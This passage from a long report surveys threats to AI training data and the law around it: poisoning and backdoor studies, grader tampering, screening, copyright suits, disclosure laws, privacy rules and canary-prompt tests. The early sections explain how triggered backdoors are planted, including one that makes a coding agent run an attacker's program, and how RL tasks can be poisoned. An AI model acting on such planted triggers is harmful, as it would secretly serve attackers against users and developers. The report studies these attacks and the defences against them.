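
Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor worked if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples an attacker needed.

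The study has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple and not very harmful behaviour. The team did not test whether the backdoors survive normal post-training, and further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor. Anthropic also points out that attackers must first get a page into the corpus, which may be their main difficulty, and that anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make it longer.

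A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a more dangerous backdoor, which makes a coding agent download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, trained models on it, then put them through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. One trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, and the other was a rare string of symbols. The table shows how often the finished agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts.

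| Weights in the model | File path as trigger (%) | Rare string as trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in plain prose, such as a note about a software update, worked far better than imitations of conversations. With the file path as the trigger, the imitations had a success rate of only 3.2% on the largest model.

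However, this attack needed far more than 250 documents, since a rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, with the rare string as trigger, the harmful command appeared for 1.4% of prompts. They did not test the file path at such low rates. It is therefore unknown whether a few hundred documents could plant a seriously harmful backdoor in a finished product.

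Larger models sometimes retain less of the effect of poisoned data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attempt to make models prefer one name over another by adding text to public discussions. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with around a billion kept less than 15%. One possible reason this differs from attacks that use a trigger is that ordinary fine-tuning can correct a general preference, but not a response to a trigger that never appears in the fine-tuning data.

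### Poisoned preferences and tasks

An attacker who wants to poison post-training data usually needs access to a developer or one of its vendors. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered 10% of a set of preference pairs so that the chosen answers expressed a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. Two models trained on the pairs adopted that view, but their scores on the related benchmark still improved, so the developer would have had no obvious reason for suspicion.

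Ten per cent is a large share. In the Olmo 3 recipe it would be 15,000 pairs, more than one dishonest rater could easily produce, though someone who controlled a vendor's files easily could. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also cites a theoretical analysis concluding that an attacker who can only add pairs may need many of them.

Reinforcement learning with automatic tests uses no outside preference labels that an attacker could corrupt, as *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes, but an attacker can poison the tasks instead. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 poisoned tasks to about 8,000 mathematics problems and did not change the grader. Each poisoned task combined a mathematics problem with a harmful request. If a model refused the request, the task's wording led it to stop before solving the problem. The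 grader checked only the mathematical answer, so refusals earned no reward.

After this training, a model with 7 billion weights gave harmful answers to 67.1% of requests that included the trigger, compared with 15.6% for a model trained on the clean problems. The first model's mathematics score and its behaviour without the trigger were almost unchanged. A correct grader therefore doesn't protect the model if it checks only part of what the model does.

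The simulated software can carry an attack too. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes how a simulator's supplier can plant a backdoor without seeing or changing the rewards. The experiments involved robots, and nobody has shown that the method works on language models. The possibility is still relevant to AI developers because they buy simulated websites and office programs from outside companies.

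### A stolen copy and an altered grader

A thief who copies 5,000 tasks helps a rival but leaves the owner's training undisturbed, whereas an intruder who alters the graders causes the owner to train its own model towards the wrong goal, even if the intruder gains nothing a rival could use. If the owner notices only after a training run, it has to find the altered files and train again. Mechanize estimates $2,400 of computation per task for five training runs, or $480 per run, so repeating one run with 5,000 tasks would cost $2.4 million. If the owner never notices, the fault reaches everyone who uses the model.

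A careful change to a grader could be hard to spot. Suppose an intruder edits the calendar task's grader to also accept any incorrect repair that installs a certain software package. The routine checks described earlier would still pass, because the untouched program would score 0 and the reference solution would score 1.

The change would affect training only if the model installed the package in some of its attempts, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of limit mathematically in a simplified form of reinforcement learning. It finds that an attacker with a limited budget can steer some systems to a chosen behaviour but not others, even when the training method has no special defences.

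Defences against copying do little to prevent tampering. A limit on outbound traffic, for example, does not stop an intruder from editing a file. To guard against tampering, a developer can give most people and programs read-only access, require a second person to approve each change, and record a cryptographic fingerprint of every approved file, which would no longer match if anyone altered even one character. The SL5 draft calls for two people to authorise sensitive operations, especially those involving model weights and encryption keys, and a developer could apply the same rule to graders. These measures do not help if a file was already harmful when it arrived.

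### Screening data from outside

The SL5 draft addresses that case with its staging area for outside data, which Thiergart and colleagues want physically separate from internal systems. Anything that fails automated screening goes into quarantine. People review quarantined items, including those on which the screening software failed or gave an unclear result, though the developer may review only a sample. The rule covers images, audio, video and code as well as text, with stricter thresholds for riskier material such as training data.

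The draft acknowledges that this may not work. It describes reliable detection as "an open research problem" and the best available methods as insufficient against sophisticated attackers. It calls for developers to fund research on detection, and its open questions include whether reliable detection is achievable at all.

Pretraining data is hard to screen for poisoned documents partly because there is so much of it. The Olmo 3 team had 9.7 billion web documents after removing duplicates. If screening wrongly flagged one in 10,000, people would have to review 970,000 harmless documents. At a minute each, that would take one person about eight years of full-time work. Screening would also have to catch nearly all the poisoned documents, since a few hundred may be enough to create a simple backdoor. Removing duplicates would not help much against an attacker like Hu and colleagues, who had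 a language model write documents on thousands of topics in dozens of styles.

Screening is more practical for smaller assets. A developer could have people read all 5,000 instructions in a collection of tasks, and could test the graders against deliberately bad solutions. For pretraining data, Hu and colleagues suggest giving more weight to trusted sources and less to anonymous web pages. Because some poisoned data will probably get through, they also recommend checking an agent's commands before they run.

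## What do copyright licences, lawsuits and disclosure laws require?

Much of the text in a training corpus belongs to other people. Contracts with the owners can limit who sees the text and how long a developer keeps it. Courts can order the developer to show the text to the opposing side in a lawsuit or to destroy it, and disclosure laws can require a public description of it. These duties apply regardless of how much a rival would gain from stealing the corpus.

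### What a licence can require

A content licence is a contract that lets a developer use someone else's material on agreed terms. The parties usually keep such contracts confidential, though court settlements and orders contain similar clauses that anyone can read. Suppose a newspaper licenses its archive to a developer for three years. The licence could oblige the developer to:

- use the archive only to train certain models, and not to display articles or pass them to another company;
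- limit access to named staff, which may rule out sending articles to a data vendor;
- store the archive separately and record which training runs used it;
- let an auditor check those records;
- delete the archive when the term ends and confirm this in writing;
- report any breach within a fixed time, such as three days.

Keeping the archive separate is difficult because developers mix sources when they build a corpus. Software that removes duplicates may keep the newspaper's copy of an article and discard one from the open web, or the reverse. The developer therefore needs to label every document with its origin and keep that label through each stage of processing. These labels make deleting the archive routine; otherwise, engineers would have to search trillions of tokens for it.

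The parties also have to agree on what counts as a copy. The developer will have trained models on the articles and may also have used a model to rewrite them as exercises. Deleting the articles does not remove what the trained models learned or memorised. A clear licence states whether the developer can keep using those models after the term ends, because the developer might otherwise have to train new ones.

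American developers often argue that they need no licence because the fair use rule allows some copying without the owner's permission. Even if the courts agree, a developer that has signed a licence would usually still have to comply with it, because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, not to breach of contract.

### When a leak harms the publisher

The formula for a thief's gain leaves out losses to the people whose work is in the stolen files. Suppose a medical publisher licenses its archive to four developers for $2 million a year each, and a small company steals a copy from one of them. The archive is worth only $300,000 to the company, so that is the most it can gain. But if the company posts the archive online, the publisher could lose much of its $8 million a year in licence fees. The publisher could still sue anyone who used the files, but it might not be able to identify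 them, or they might be in a country where suing is impractical.

If someone steals a publisher's archive from a developer that licensed it, the developer might lose very little, because its competitors could already license the same material. A developer that considered only its own loss and the thief's gain would therefore spend too little on protecting the archive. Licence terms can correct this by making the developer pay for the publisher's losses after a breach.

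### The destruction terms in Bartz v. Anthropic

Authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated books from two online collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that it was fair use to train on books and to scan books the company had bought, but not to keep a permanent library of pirated copies. The two sides settled for $1.5 billion before trial.

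The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from the two collections "and any copies that originate from the torrented copies". (Torrenting means downloading a file in pieces from other users' computers.) Anthropic does not have to delete scanned copies of the same books. Because a pirated file and a scan may contain identical text, Anthropic can tell which one it must destroy only from a record of where each file came from.

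Anthropic must destroy the files and certify this in writing within 30 days of the final judgment. The US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval on 20 July 2026 in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), which put the deadline at about 19 August. The certificate goes to the authors' lawyers, so Anthropic could have met the deadline without any public sign of it. Two appeals filed in August challenge only the lawyers' fees, according to Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026).

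One author asked the court to make Anthropic delete its models too. The court said this was beyond the scope of the settlement, and noted Anthropic's statement that no part of the two collections was in the training corpus of any model it had released commercially. The settlement covers past copying of the listed books up to 25 August 2025. It is not a licence, and the authors can still sue over later conduct or over what the models produce.

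Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement works out at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books. Buying a copy of each at an assumed $20 would have cost about $9.6 million, less than 1% of the settlement. The settlement covers claims about Anthropic's own copying, so it can't be used to predict what a developer would owe if someone stole its data. But it shows that the replacement cost of a text can be a poor guide to the legal cost of mishandling it.

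### A corpus as evidence against its holder

A corpus can show what a developer copied and sometimes where the copies came from. In the Anthropic case, catalogue data for the pirated books helped match them to the copyright registrations that authors needed to make a claim.

Deleting pirated training data does not necessarily end a developer's legal problems, as OpenAI found. In 2018, one of its employees downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis, and OpenAI turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022, before any authors had sued. In 2024, its lawyers wrote that it had deleted them because it no longer used them. OpenAI later withdrew that explanation and refused to discuss its reasons, saying they involved confidential legal advice.

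In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that OpenAI had lost the right to keep that advice secret. District Judge Stein (2026) overruled her in February in *Opinion & Order*, finding that the lawyers' letters had not revealed any legal advice and that OpenAI was not claiming in its defence that it had believed its copying was lawful. Giving up that defence could be expensive, because a court can limit damages to $200 per infringement if it succeeds, but can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement.

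The ruling protects OpenAI's conversations with its lawyers, but not the datasets. OpenAI eventually recovered versions of both datasets and handed them over, though the authors contend that these are incomplete. The deletion led to years of argument over OpenAI's motives, and its opponents still obtained much of the data.

In the United States, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Secrecy does not excuse destroying a dataset, because a court can restrict who sees it. If a company destroys electronic evidence to keep it from an opponent, and nothing can replace it, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company, or may decide the case against the company.

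This duty to preserve files can conflict with a licence that requires deleting them. The Anthropic settlement avoids the conflict by exempting files that the law requires the company to preserve. An ordinary licence could include the same exception, and the developer could move the files to locked storage that its lawyers can access but its training software cannot. A thief could still steal these files, which the developer would otherwise have deleted.

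### Inspecting training data in a locked room

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations have since joined the case. The plaintiffs wanted to search the training data for their articles, while the companies wanted to keep the data secret. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) shows how a court can accommodate both. It covers data that Microsoft holds and that was used to post-train OpenAI's models. The main rules are:

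- Microsoft provides the data on a secured laptop in a secure room, cut off from unauthorised devices.
- Inspectors sign a non-disclosure agreement. Microsoft receives their names five business days before their first visit, and they show identification and sign a log.
- They may not bring in phones, cameras or drives. Microsoft may watch them from outside the room, but only to prevent copying.
- They may run automated searches, for several days without a break if they give notice.
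- They may record file names, numbers of matches and similar statistics, but "may not copy any Training Data itself into any notes".
- They may request copies of "reasonable and limited portions" for court filings. Microsoft has seven business days to supply them or object.

A licence could set similar rules for audits. They would protect a large corpus better than a small set of graders, because a few printed pages would reveal almost nothing about trillions of tokens but could contain several hidden tests in full.

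The right to inspect data is of little use without a good way to search it. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it had misrepresented for two years how well it could search its training datasets and chat logs. They argued that an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicted the company's earlier claims (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). OpenAI did not immediately comment. In March the judge had put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions and ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs of its models' output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

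On 2 November 2026, the court had not yet decided the main question, whether the training was fair use, and was considering requests to rule without a full trial. OpenAI had just published extracts from 20 briefs supporting it, including one from the US government. One of the briefs' main arguments is that training transforms works into something new because it analyses them instead of distributing them (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The newspapers reply that OpenAI copied millions of articles to build a product that competes with them for readers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side. It considers the training probably fair, but not the chatbot's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers.

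The publishers claim 10.8 million works. At $750 each, the usual legal minimum for infringement, damages would come to $8.1 billion, although a court might count the works differently. Both sides therefore have a strong interest in what a search of the data finds.

### What makes a dataset a trade secret?

Copyright mostly protects the people who wrote the text in a corpus. A developer that wants legal protection for its own work on the corpus often relies on trade-secret law. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information qualifies if it meets two conditions:

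1. The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
2. It has economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

Proper means include independent discovery and taking apart a product that one has lawfully obtained. European law has a similar test.

An ordinary web page does not meet the second condition, but a selection of public pages can meet it if nobody else knows which pages the developer chose or how it weighted them. A mixing recipe, a guide for raters and a set of hidden tests can also qualify, though all of these can lose protection. For example, if another company works out an equally good recipe, the developer cannot stop it from using that recipe, and if many companies do so, the recipe is no longer a secret.

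Reasonable measures do not have to be perfect, so a successful theft does not prove that the owner was careless. Courts look at measures such as passwords, access limits, confidentiality agreements and requirements for suppliers. The confidential markings on Google's manuals at Scale AI would help Google, but the open links would not. A court would probably ask whether Google had required Scale to restrict access, and whether it ever checked. A developer that leaves its graders in an open folder may therefore lose the right to sue if someone takes them.

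A company can also have a trade secret and still lose its case. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed xAI's revised complaint against OpenAI for much the same reason as the first, this time without letting xAI try again, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

### What the EU requires developers to publish

A disclosure law can destroy a secret by requiring its owner to publish it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the contents of the summary, which covers every stage of training, including post-training.

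| Type of data | Must be public | May stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link | Share of the training mix |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images or another type | Licensors, titles and prices |
| Other private datasets | Names, if already publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names not publicly known |
| Scraped web pages | Crawlers, collection dates, types of site and the top 10% of domain names | Other domains and individual pages |
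| Users' data | Whether the developer used it, and from which services | The data itself |
| Synthetic data | Models that produced it, by name if they are on the market | Prompts and generated text |
| Other sources, such as commissioned human judgements | A description | Individual records |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used in training. Smaller companies need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The summary must also describe how the developer respects website owners' refusals to let it use their content, and how it removes illegal material. Developers give the total size of each type of data only as a broad range. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 gives the highest ranges for text and images, which are more than 10 trillion tokens and more than a billion images, so its text corpus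 could be 11 trillion tokens or several times that.

The Commission explains that this level of detail is a compromise. Copyright owners and people whose data a developer has used need enough information to exercise their rights, while developers have a legitimate interest in hiding their exact data mix and methods. The Commission requires little detail about licensed data because the rights holders already know about the deal. Developers do not have to list individual works, but the Commission recommends that they tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular site.

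The list of domains is likely to be the longest part of a summary, and its rules are the least clear. The template calls for a representative list but gives no method for making one. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, noted that it was unclear whether developers should rank sites separately for each type of content, such as text or video, or all together. Video files are so large that a combined ranking by file size might fill the list with video sites and omit many newspapers.

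The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027. The notice set 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million.

A rival would learn fairly little from such a summary. The summary would not reveal the filters, the proportions or the hidden tests, and the rival could already download the public datasets. The domain list might point it to some useful sites it had overlooked.

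### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to generative AI systems that the public in California can use. It requires a "high-level summary" of the training datasets that covers twelve topics, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains. Five concern the data and its use: the sources or owners of the datasets, how the datasets serve the system's purpose, the number of data points (a range is enough), the types of data points, and when the developer first used the datasets. Four concern rights and privacy: whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information. The other three are the collection period, any cleaning or modification and its purpose, and the use of synthetic data.

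Popular AI points out that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works. The twelve topics also do not include the proportions of a mix or the code of a filter. But the law has no general exception for trade secrets, and its requirement to disclose "sources or owners" could reveal more about licensed data than the EU template, which requires only a ticked box and a data type for such data. Naming a hospital group as the owner, for example, could reveal a planned product. A vaguer description, such as "licensed medical records", would reveal less, but it is unclear whether it would satisfy the law.

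xAI sued California in December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are valuable precisely because they are not public, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Its claims rest on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports. The First protects free speech, which can include a right not to be forced to speak. The Fifth bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Fourteenth requires states to follow due process.

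California responds that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech and filed a brief in the case, argues that a few large companies control information about AI systems, and that disclosure would help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming other people's data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are already working to comply.

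CAIDP's objection is only partly convincing, because a developer's choice of sources can be a secret even if the developer owns none of them. But xAI would have to show that a high-level summary reveals that choice. If a corpus is made mostly of web pages, a competitor would not learn much from a summary. xAI has a better case where a single unusual source reveals a developer's plan.

In a preliminary decision on 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to prove the law unconstitutional (Claims Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). The appeals court heard arguments on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November.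 In the meantime, California can enforce the law against xAI.

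## What does privacy law add when the data comes from people?

Privacy law protects the people a dataset describes, regardless of who owns the dataset or what it is worth. Europe's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers any information about an identifiable person. At an AI developer, this includes users' conversations, the identity documents of people who rate answers, and names on crawled web pages. The United States has no equivalent national law, but it restricts sales of Americans' data to certain countries. Its courts can also order a company to keep data that users have deleted.

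### From chat log to training example

Suppose a user wants help with the calendar program and pastes in a page of her own calendar, including the entry "29 February, 9:00, chemotherapy, Dr Hall". The conversation shows a real bug, so it would make a useful training example, but it also reveals her health. It would typically go through these steps:

1. **Logging.** The service stores the conversation under her account, and a retention limit begins to apply.
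2. **Permission.** Software checks whether her type of account and her settings allow training. Her consent or opt-out takes effect here.
3. **Pseudonymisation.** The developer replaces her name and account number with a code. The calendar entry stays as it was.
4. **Filtering.** Programs look for phone numbers, passwords and similar details in the text and remove them. Others discard conversations that would make poor examples.
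5. **Review.** Employees or contractors may read the conversation, rate the answer or write a better one.
6. **Training.** The developer copies the example into a training set and trains a model on it.

If she opts out after the last step, the developer can leave her conversation out of future training, but the existing model has already learned from it.

Under the GDPR, consent requires an active choice, so a training setting that is on by default does not count as consent, even if users can opt out. A developer that uses such a setting usually relies on "legitimate interest" instead. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy authorities, sets out the test in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The developer must have a lawful and specific interest, have no less intrusive way to pursue it, and show that people's own interests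 do not outweigh it. The last part depends partly on what people could reasonably expect; for example, a user who asked for a bug fix might not expect a contractor to read about her chemotherapy.

The table compares the consumer terms of three developers at the end of 2025. All three revise their terms often.

| | Anthropic (Claude) | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Google (Gemini app) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats | If the user's training setting is on | Unless the user opts out | If the user's activity setting is on |
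| Usual retention | Up to 30 days after the user deletes a chat | Up to 30 days after the user deletes a chat | 18 months by default, or up to 72 hours with the activity setting off |
| Longer retention | Up to 5 years if the user allows training | If law or security requires it | Up to 3 years for chats that reviewers have read |

None of the three trains on business customers' data by default. But if a consumer opts out of training and later rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic or OpenAI may still use that conversation for training.

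Retention limits determine how much a thief can take at once. If usage is constant, a service that keeps every chat for five years holds about 61 times as many as one that keeps them for 30 days. Developers also keep chats for reasons other than training, such as detecting misuse. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring businesses that use Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their conversations for 30 days. It later announced that customers with zero-retention agreements would be able to store the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers instead.

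### Raters' passports and screen recordings

Data vendors hold personal data about the people who write and judge answers. They check identity documents, record interviews and sometimes capture contractors' screens to monitor their work. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* reports that Mercor faced at least seven class actions after the breach, and that the exposed data included biometrics and screenshots. A screenshot may show both a contractor's private messages and a developer's secret instructions.

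These files can need strict protection even if they are worthless to a rival. Suppose a vendor still has passport scans and interview videos from 10,000 people who rated answers in 2023. The files contain no judgements and no information about any developer's plans, so C, T and I in the earlier formula are all zero, and a rival developer would gain nothing. But if a criminal steals the files and each person loses $220 in fees and time replacing a passport, the theft costs them $2.2 million in total, before any fraud. The vendor could avoid most of this risk by deleting the scans after checking them and keeping only a note of the result, unless another law requires it to keep a copy.

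### Which GDPR duties affect security?

Five articles of the GDPR are especially relevant:

- **Article 5** limits personal data to what the stated purpose requires (minimisation) and forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than necessary (storage limitation).
- **Article 17** gives people a right to erasure in certain cases, for example if they withdraw consent or the company no longer needs the data. The company normally has a month to respond.
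- **Article 32** requires security suited to the risk. A company may consider the cost and the available technology, but must weigh them against how likely and how severe the harm to people would be. The article mentions encryption, pseudonymisation and regular testing.
- **Article 33** requires a company to notify the privacy authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A supplier must tell its customer without undue delay.
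- **Article 34** requires the company to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. It makes an exception if, for example, encryption keeps the thief from reading the data.

Article 32 therefore bases the required level of security on the harm to people, not on a rival's possible gain. Fines for violating Articles 32 to 34 can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are twice as high for Articles 5 and 17.

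Pseudonymisation can make erasure harder. If a developer destroys every link between a conversation and its author, it can no longer find the conversation when she asks for its deletion. Google separates chats from users' accounts before reviewers read them, and keeps these chats even if the user deletes her history. Keeping the link in a separate, locked file solves this but gives the developer another file to protect. The developer also has to record which training sets contain each conversation, as it must for a licensed newspaper archive.

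### When does a trained model count as anonymous?

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so if a model trained on personal data is anonymous, a developer can use it without regard to the rights of the people in the training data. Hamburg's privacy authority argued in July 2024 that language models do not store personal data. That December, after a request from the Irish authority, the EDPB concluded instead that authorities must judge each model individually.

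In the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

1. that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model;
2. that someone could obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident.

The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. It takes into account the training data, how the developer releases the model, the money and time an attacker would need, and the available technology. Some models fail the assessment because of what they are designed to do, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice.

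The opinion gives no number for "insignificant". Suppose a model contains traces of 10 million people, and an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of recovering each person's data. Each person's risk is tiny, but the attacker could expect to recover data about roughly ten people. An authority could reasonably decide that this risk is insignificant or that it is not. Since both open and closed models can reproduce some of their training text, a general claim of anonymity is hard to defend.

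The test also connects privacy to the security of weights, because the EDPB wants authorities to consider direct access to a model and its unintended disclosure. A filter that stops a chatbot from giving out phone numbers would not be enough to make the model anonymous if someone who stole the weights could recover the numbers without it. A developer with strong security has a better argument that outsiders are unlikely to get that access. If its model is not anonymous, theft of the weights could itself count as a personal data breach.

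A developer might also have used personal data unlawfully in training. The EDPB describes three situations:

- If the same company trains and uses a model that still contains personal data, the authority decides case by case whether the original violation makes the later use unlawful.
- If another company uses the model, the authority should consider whether that company checked how the developer had obtained the data.
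- If the developer makes the model truly anonymous before anyone uses it, the original violation should not affect the model's later use.

Anonymity is therefore very useful to a developer whose training set may violate privacy law, but authorities can still penalize the original violation.

### Where the GDPR amendments stand

EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their text would add an article on AI to the GDPR. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that it would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interest, without asking for consent, when they process personal data to develop or run an AI model. Many developers already rely on legitimate interest, but its use for training has been legally disputed.

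White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU member states would keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. A narrower definition could have put some coded chat logs outside the law. The rules on reporting breaches would also change, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The Commission's original proposal would have required companies to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches and given them 96 hours to do so instead of 72.

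None of this is law yet. KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. The Parliament, the governments and the Commission must then agree on a text. The privacy campaign group noyb says the change creates "massive loopholes for AI" and calls it digital expropriation. A legal basis for training would not by itself remove the duty to secure the data, so the proposed article on AI would barely reduce what a developer must spend on protection.

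### The US rule on bulk sensitive data

The US Justice Department's rule on sensitive personal data is a national-security measure. It took effect in April 2025 and named six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule applies when a transaction gives one of these countries, or a "covered person" connected with it, access to more than a threshold amount of Americans' data. Transactions with the same party over the previous 12 months count together toward the threshold.

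| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genetic sequences | More than 100 people |
| Certain other molecular data, such as data on proteins | More than 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face or voice prints | More than 1,000 people |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health data | More than 10,000 people |
| Financial data | More than 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | More than 100,000 people |

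The rule generally forbids selling or licensing such data to a covered person. It allows employment, supplier and investment agreements only if the American company follows government security requirements. The thresholds apply even to encrypted or pseudonymised data. But the rule excludes information that anyone can lawfully read on open websites, which covers much of an ordinary web crawl.

Chat logs could easily exceed the health threshold. If 2% of American users mention a medical condition, a training set with conversations from just over 500,000 American users would contain health data on more than 10,000 people. An American company could not legally sell that set to a Chinese developer, which is an exception to Lawfare's observation that almost no law stops American vendors from selling to Chinese developers. The rule would not stop a vendor from selling coding tasks or legal exercises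 that contain no personal data.

The rule can also affect how developers hire contractors. Covered persons include people who live mainly in a country of concern or work for a company based there. If an American developer hires a company in China to rate those 500,000 users' conversations, the developer has to meet the security requirements, for example by preventing the raters from accessing identifiable health data. A rater in Kenya with no such connections is not a covered person, and neither is a Chinese citizen who lives in the United States and works for an American company. However, an American company that sells the data to a buyer in a foreign country that is not a country of concern must forbid the buyer to resell it to a covered person.

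Even access to a finished model can fall under the rule. One of the rule's examples describes a company that trains a chatbot on Americans' health data and sells subscriptions to covered persons. The sale is illegal if the company knows or should know that the chatbot can reproduce the data. Like the EDPB, the Justice Department therefore treats training data that can be extracted from a model as data that the model's users can obtain.

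### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

In the New York Times case, the news organisations worried that OpenAI was deleting evidence whenever ChatGPT users deleted their chats. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to erase, but not those of customers on Enterprise and Edu plans or with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promises to users, but Judge Stein upheld it in June.

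OpenAI's general duty to save new logs ended in late September 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. Stein upheld that order as well.

European law only partly resolves the conflict. Article 17 of the GDPR makes an exception for data needed for legal claims, but the GDPR also limits the recognition of foreign court orders, and its storage limits still apply to data the claims do not require. A company in this position can move the logs to a separate system that only a small legal and security team can access, as OpenAI did.

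The order also gave thieves a new target. People probably delete sensitive conversations more often than harmless ones, so the preserved conversations may have been more damaging if stolen, on average, than ordinary ones. Preserving a random sample would have created a smaller target. If one conversation in 100,000 reproduced a newspaper article, a sample of 20 million would contain about 200 cases, enough to estimate how often it happens. But a sample could miss the conversation a newspaper needs to prove a claim about one article.

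### Planted secrets at AI providers

In 2026, the security company Dragos tested whether prompts stay private after a user sends them. It put fake secrets into about two million prompts and found evidence of breaches at three providers, according to *Three breaches, endless leaks* by its research chief, Moore (2026). Each prompt contained a unique web link and credentials for Amazon's cloud service. The credentials opened only empty accounts that Dragos monitored. If anyone tried to use the credentials, Dragos could tell which prompt that person had read, where it had sent the prompt and which privacy setting it had chosen.

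Dragos sent the prompts between July and November. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), in the largest theft someone took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Those requests included a couple of hundred cloud keys. The thief tested some keys within hours and tried to use them to run AI models at the account owner's expense. Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems, though nobody has confirmed this.

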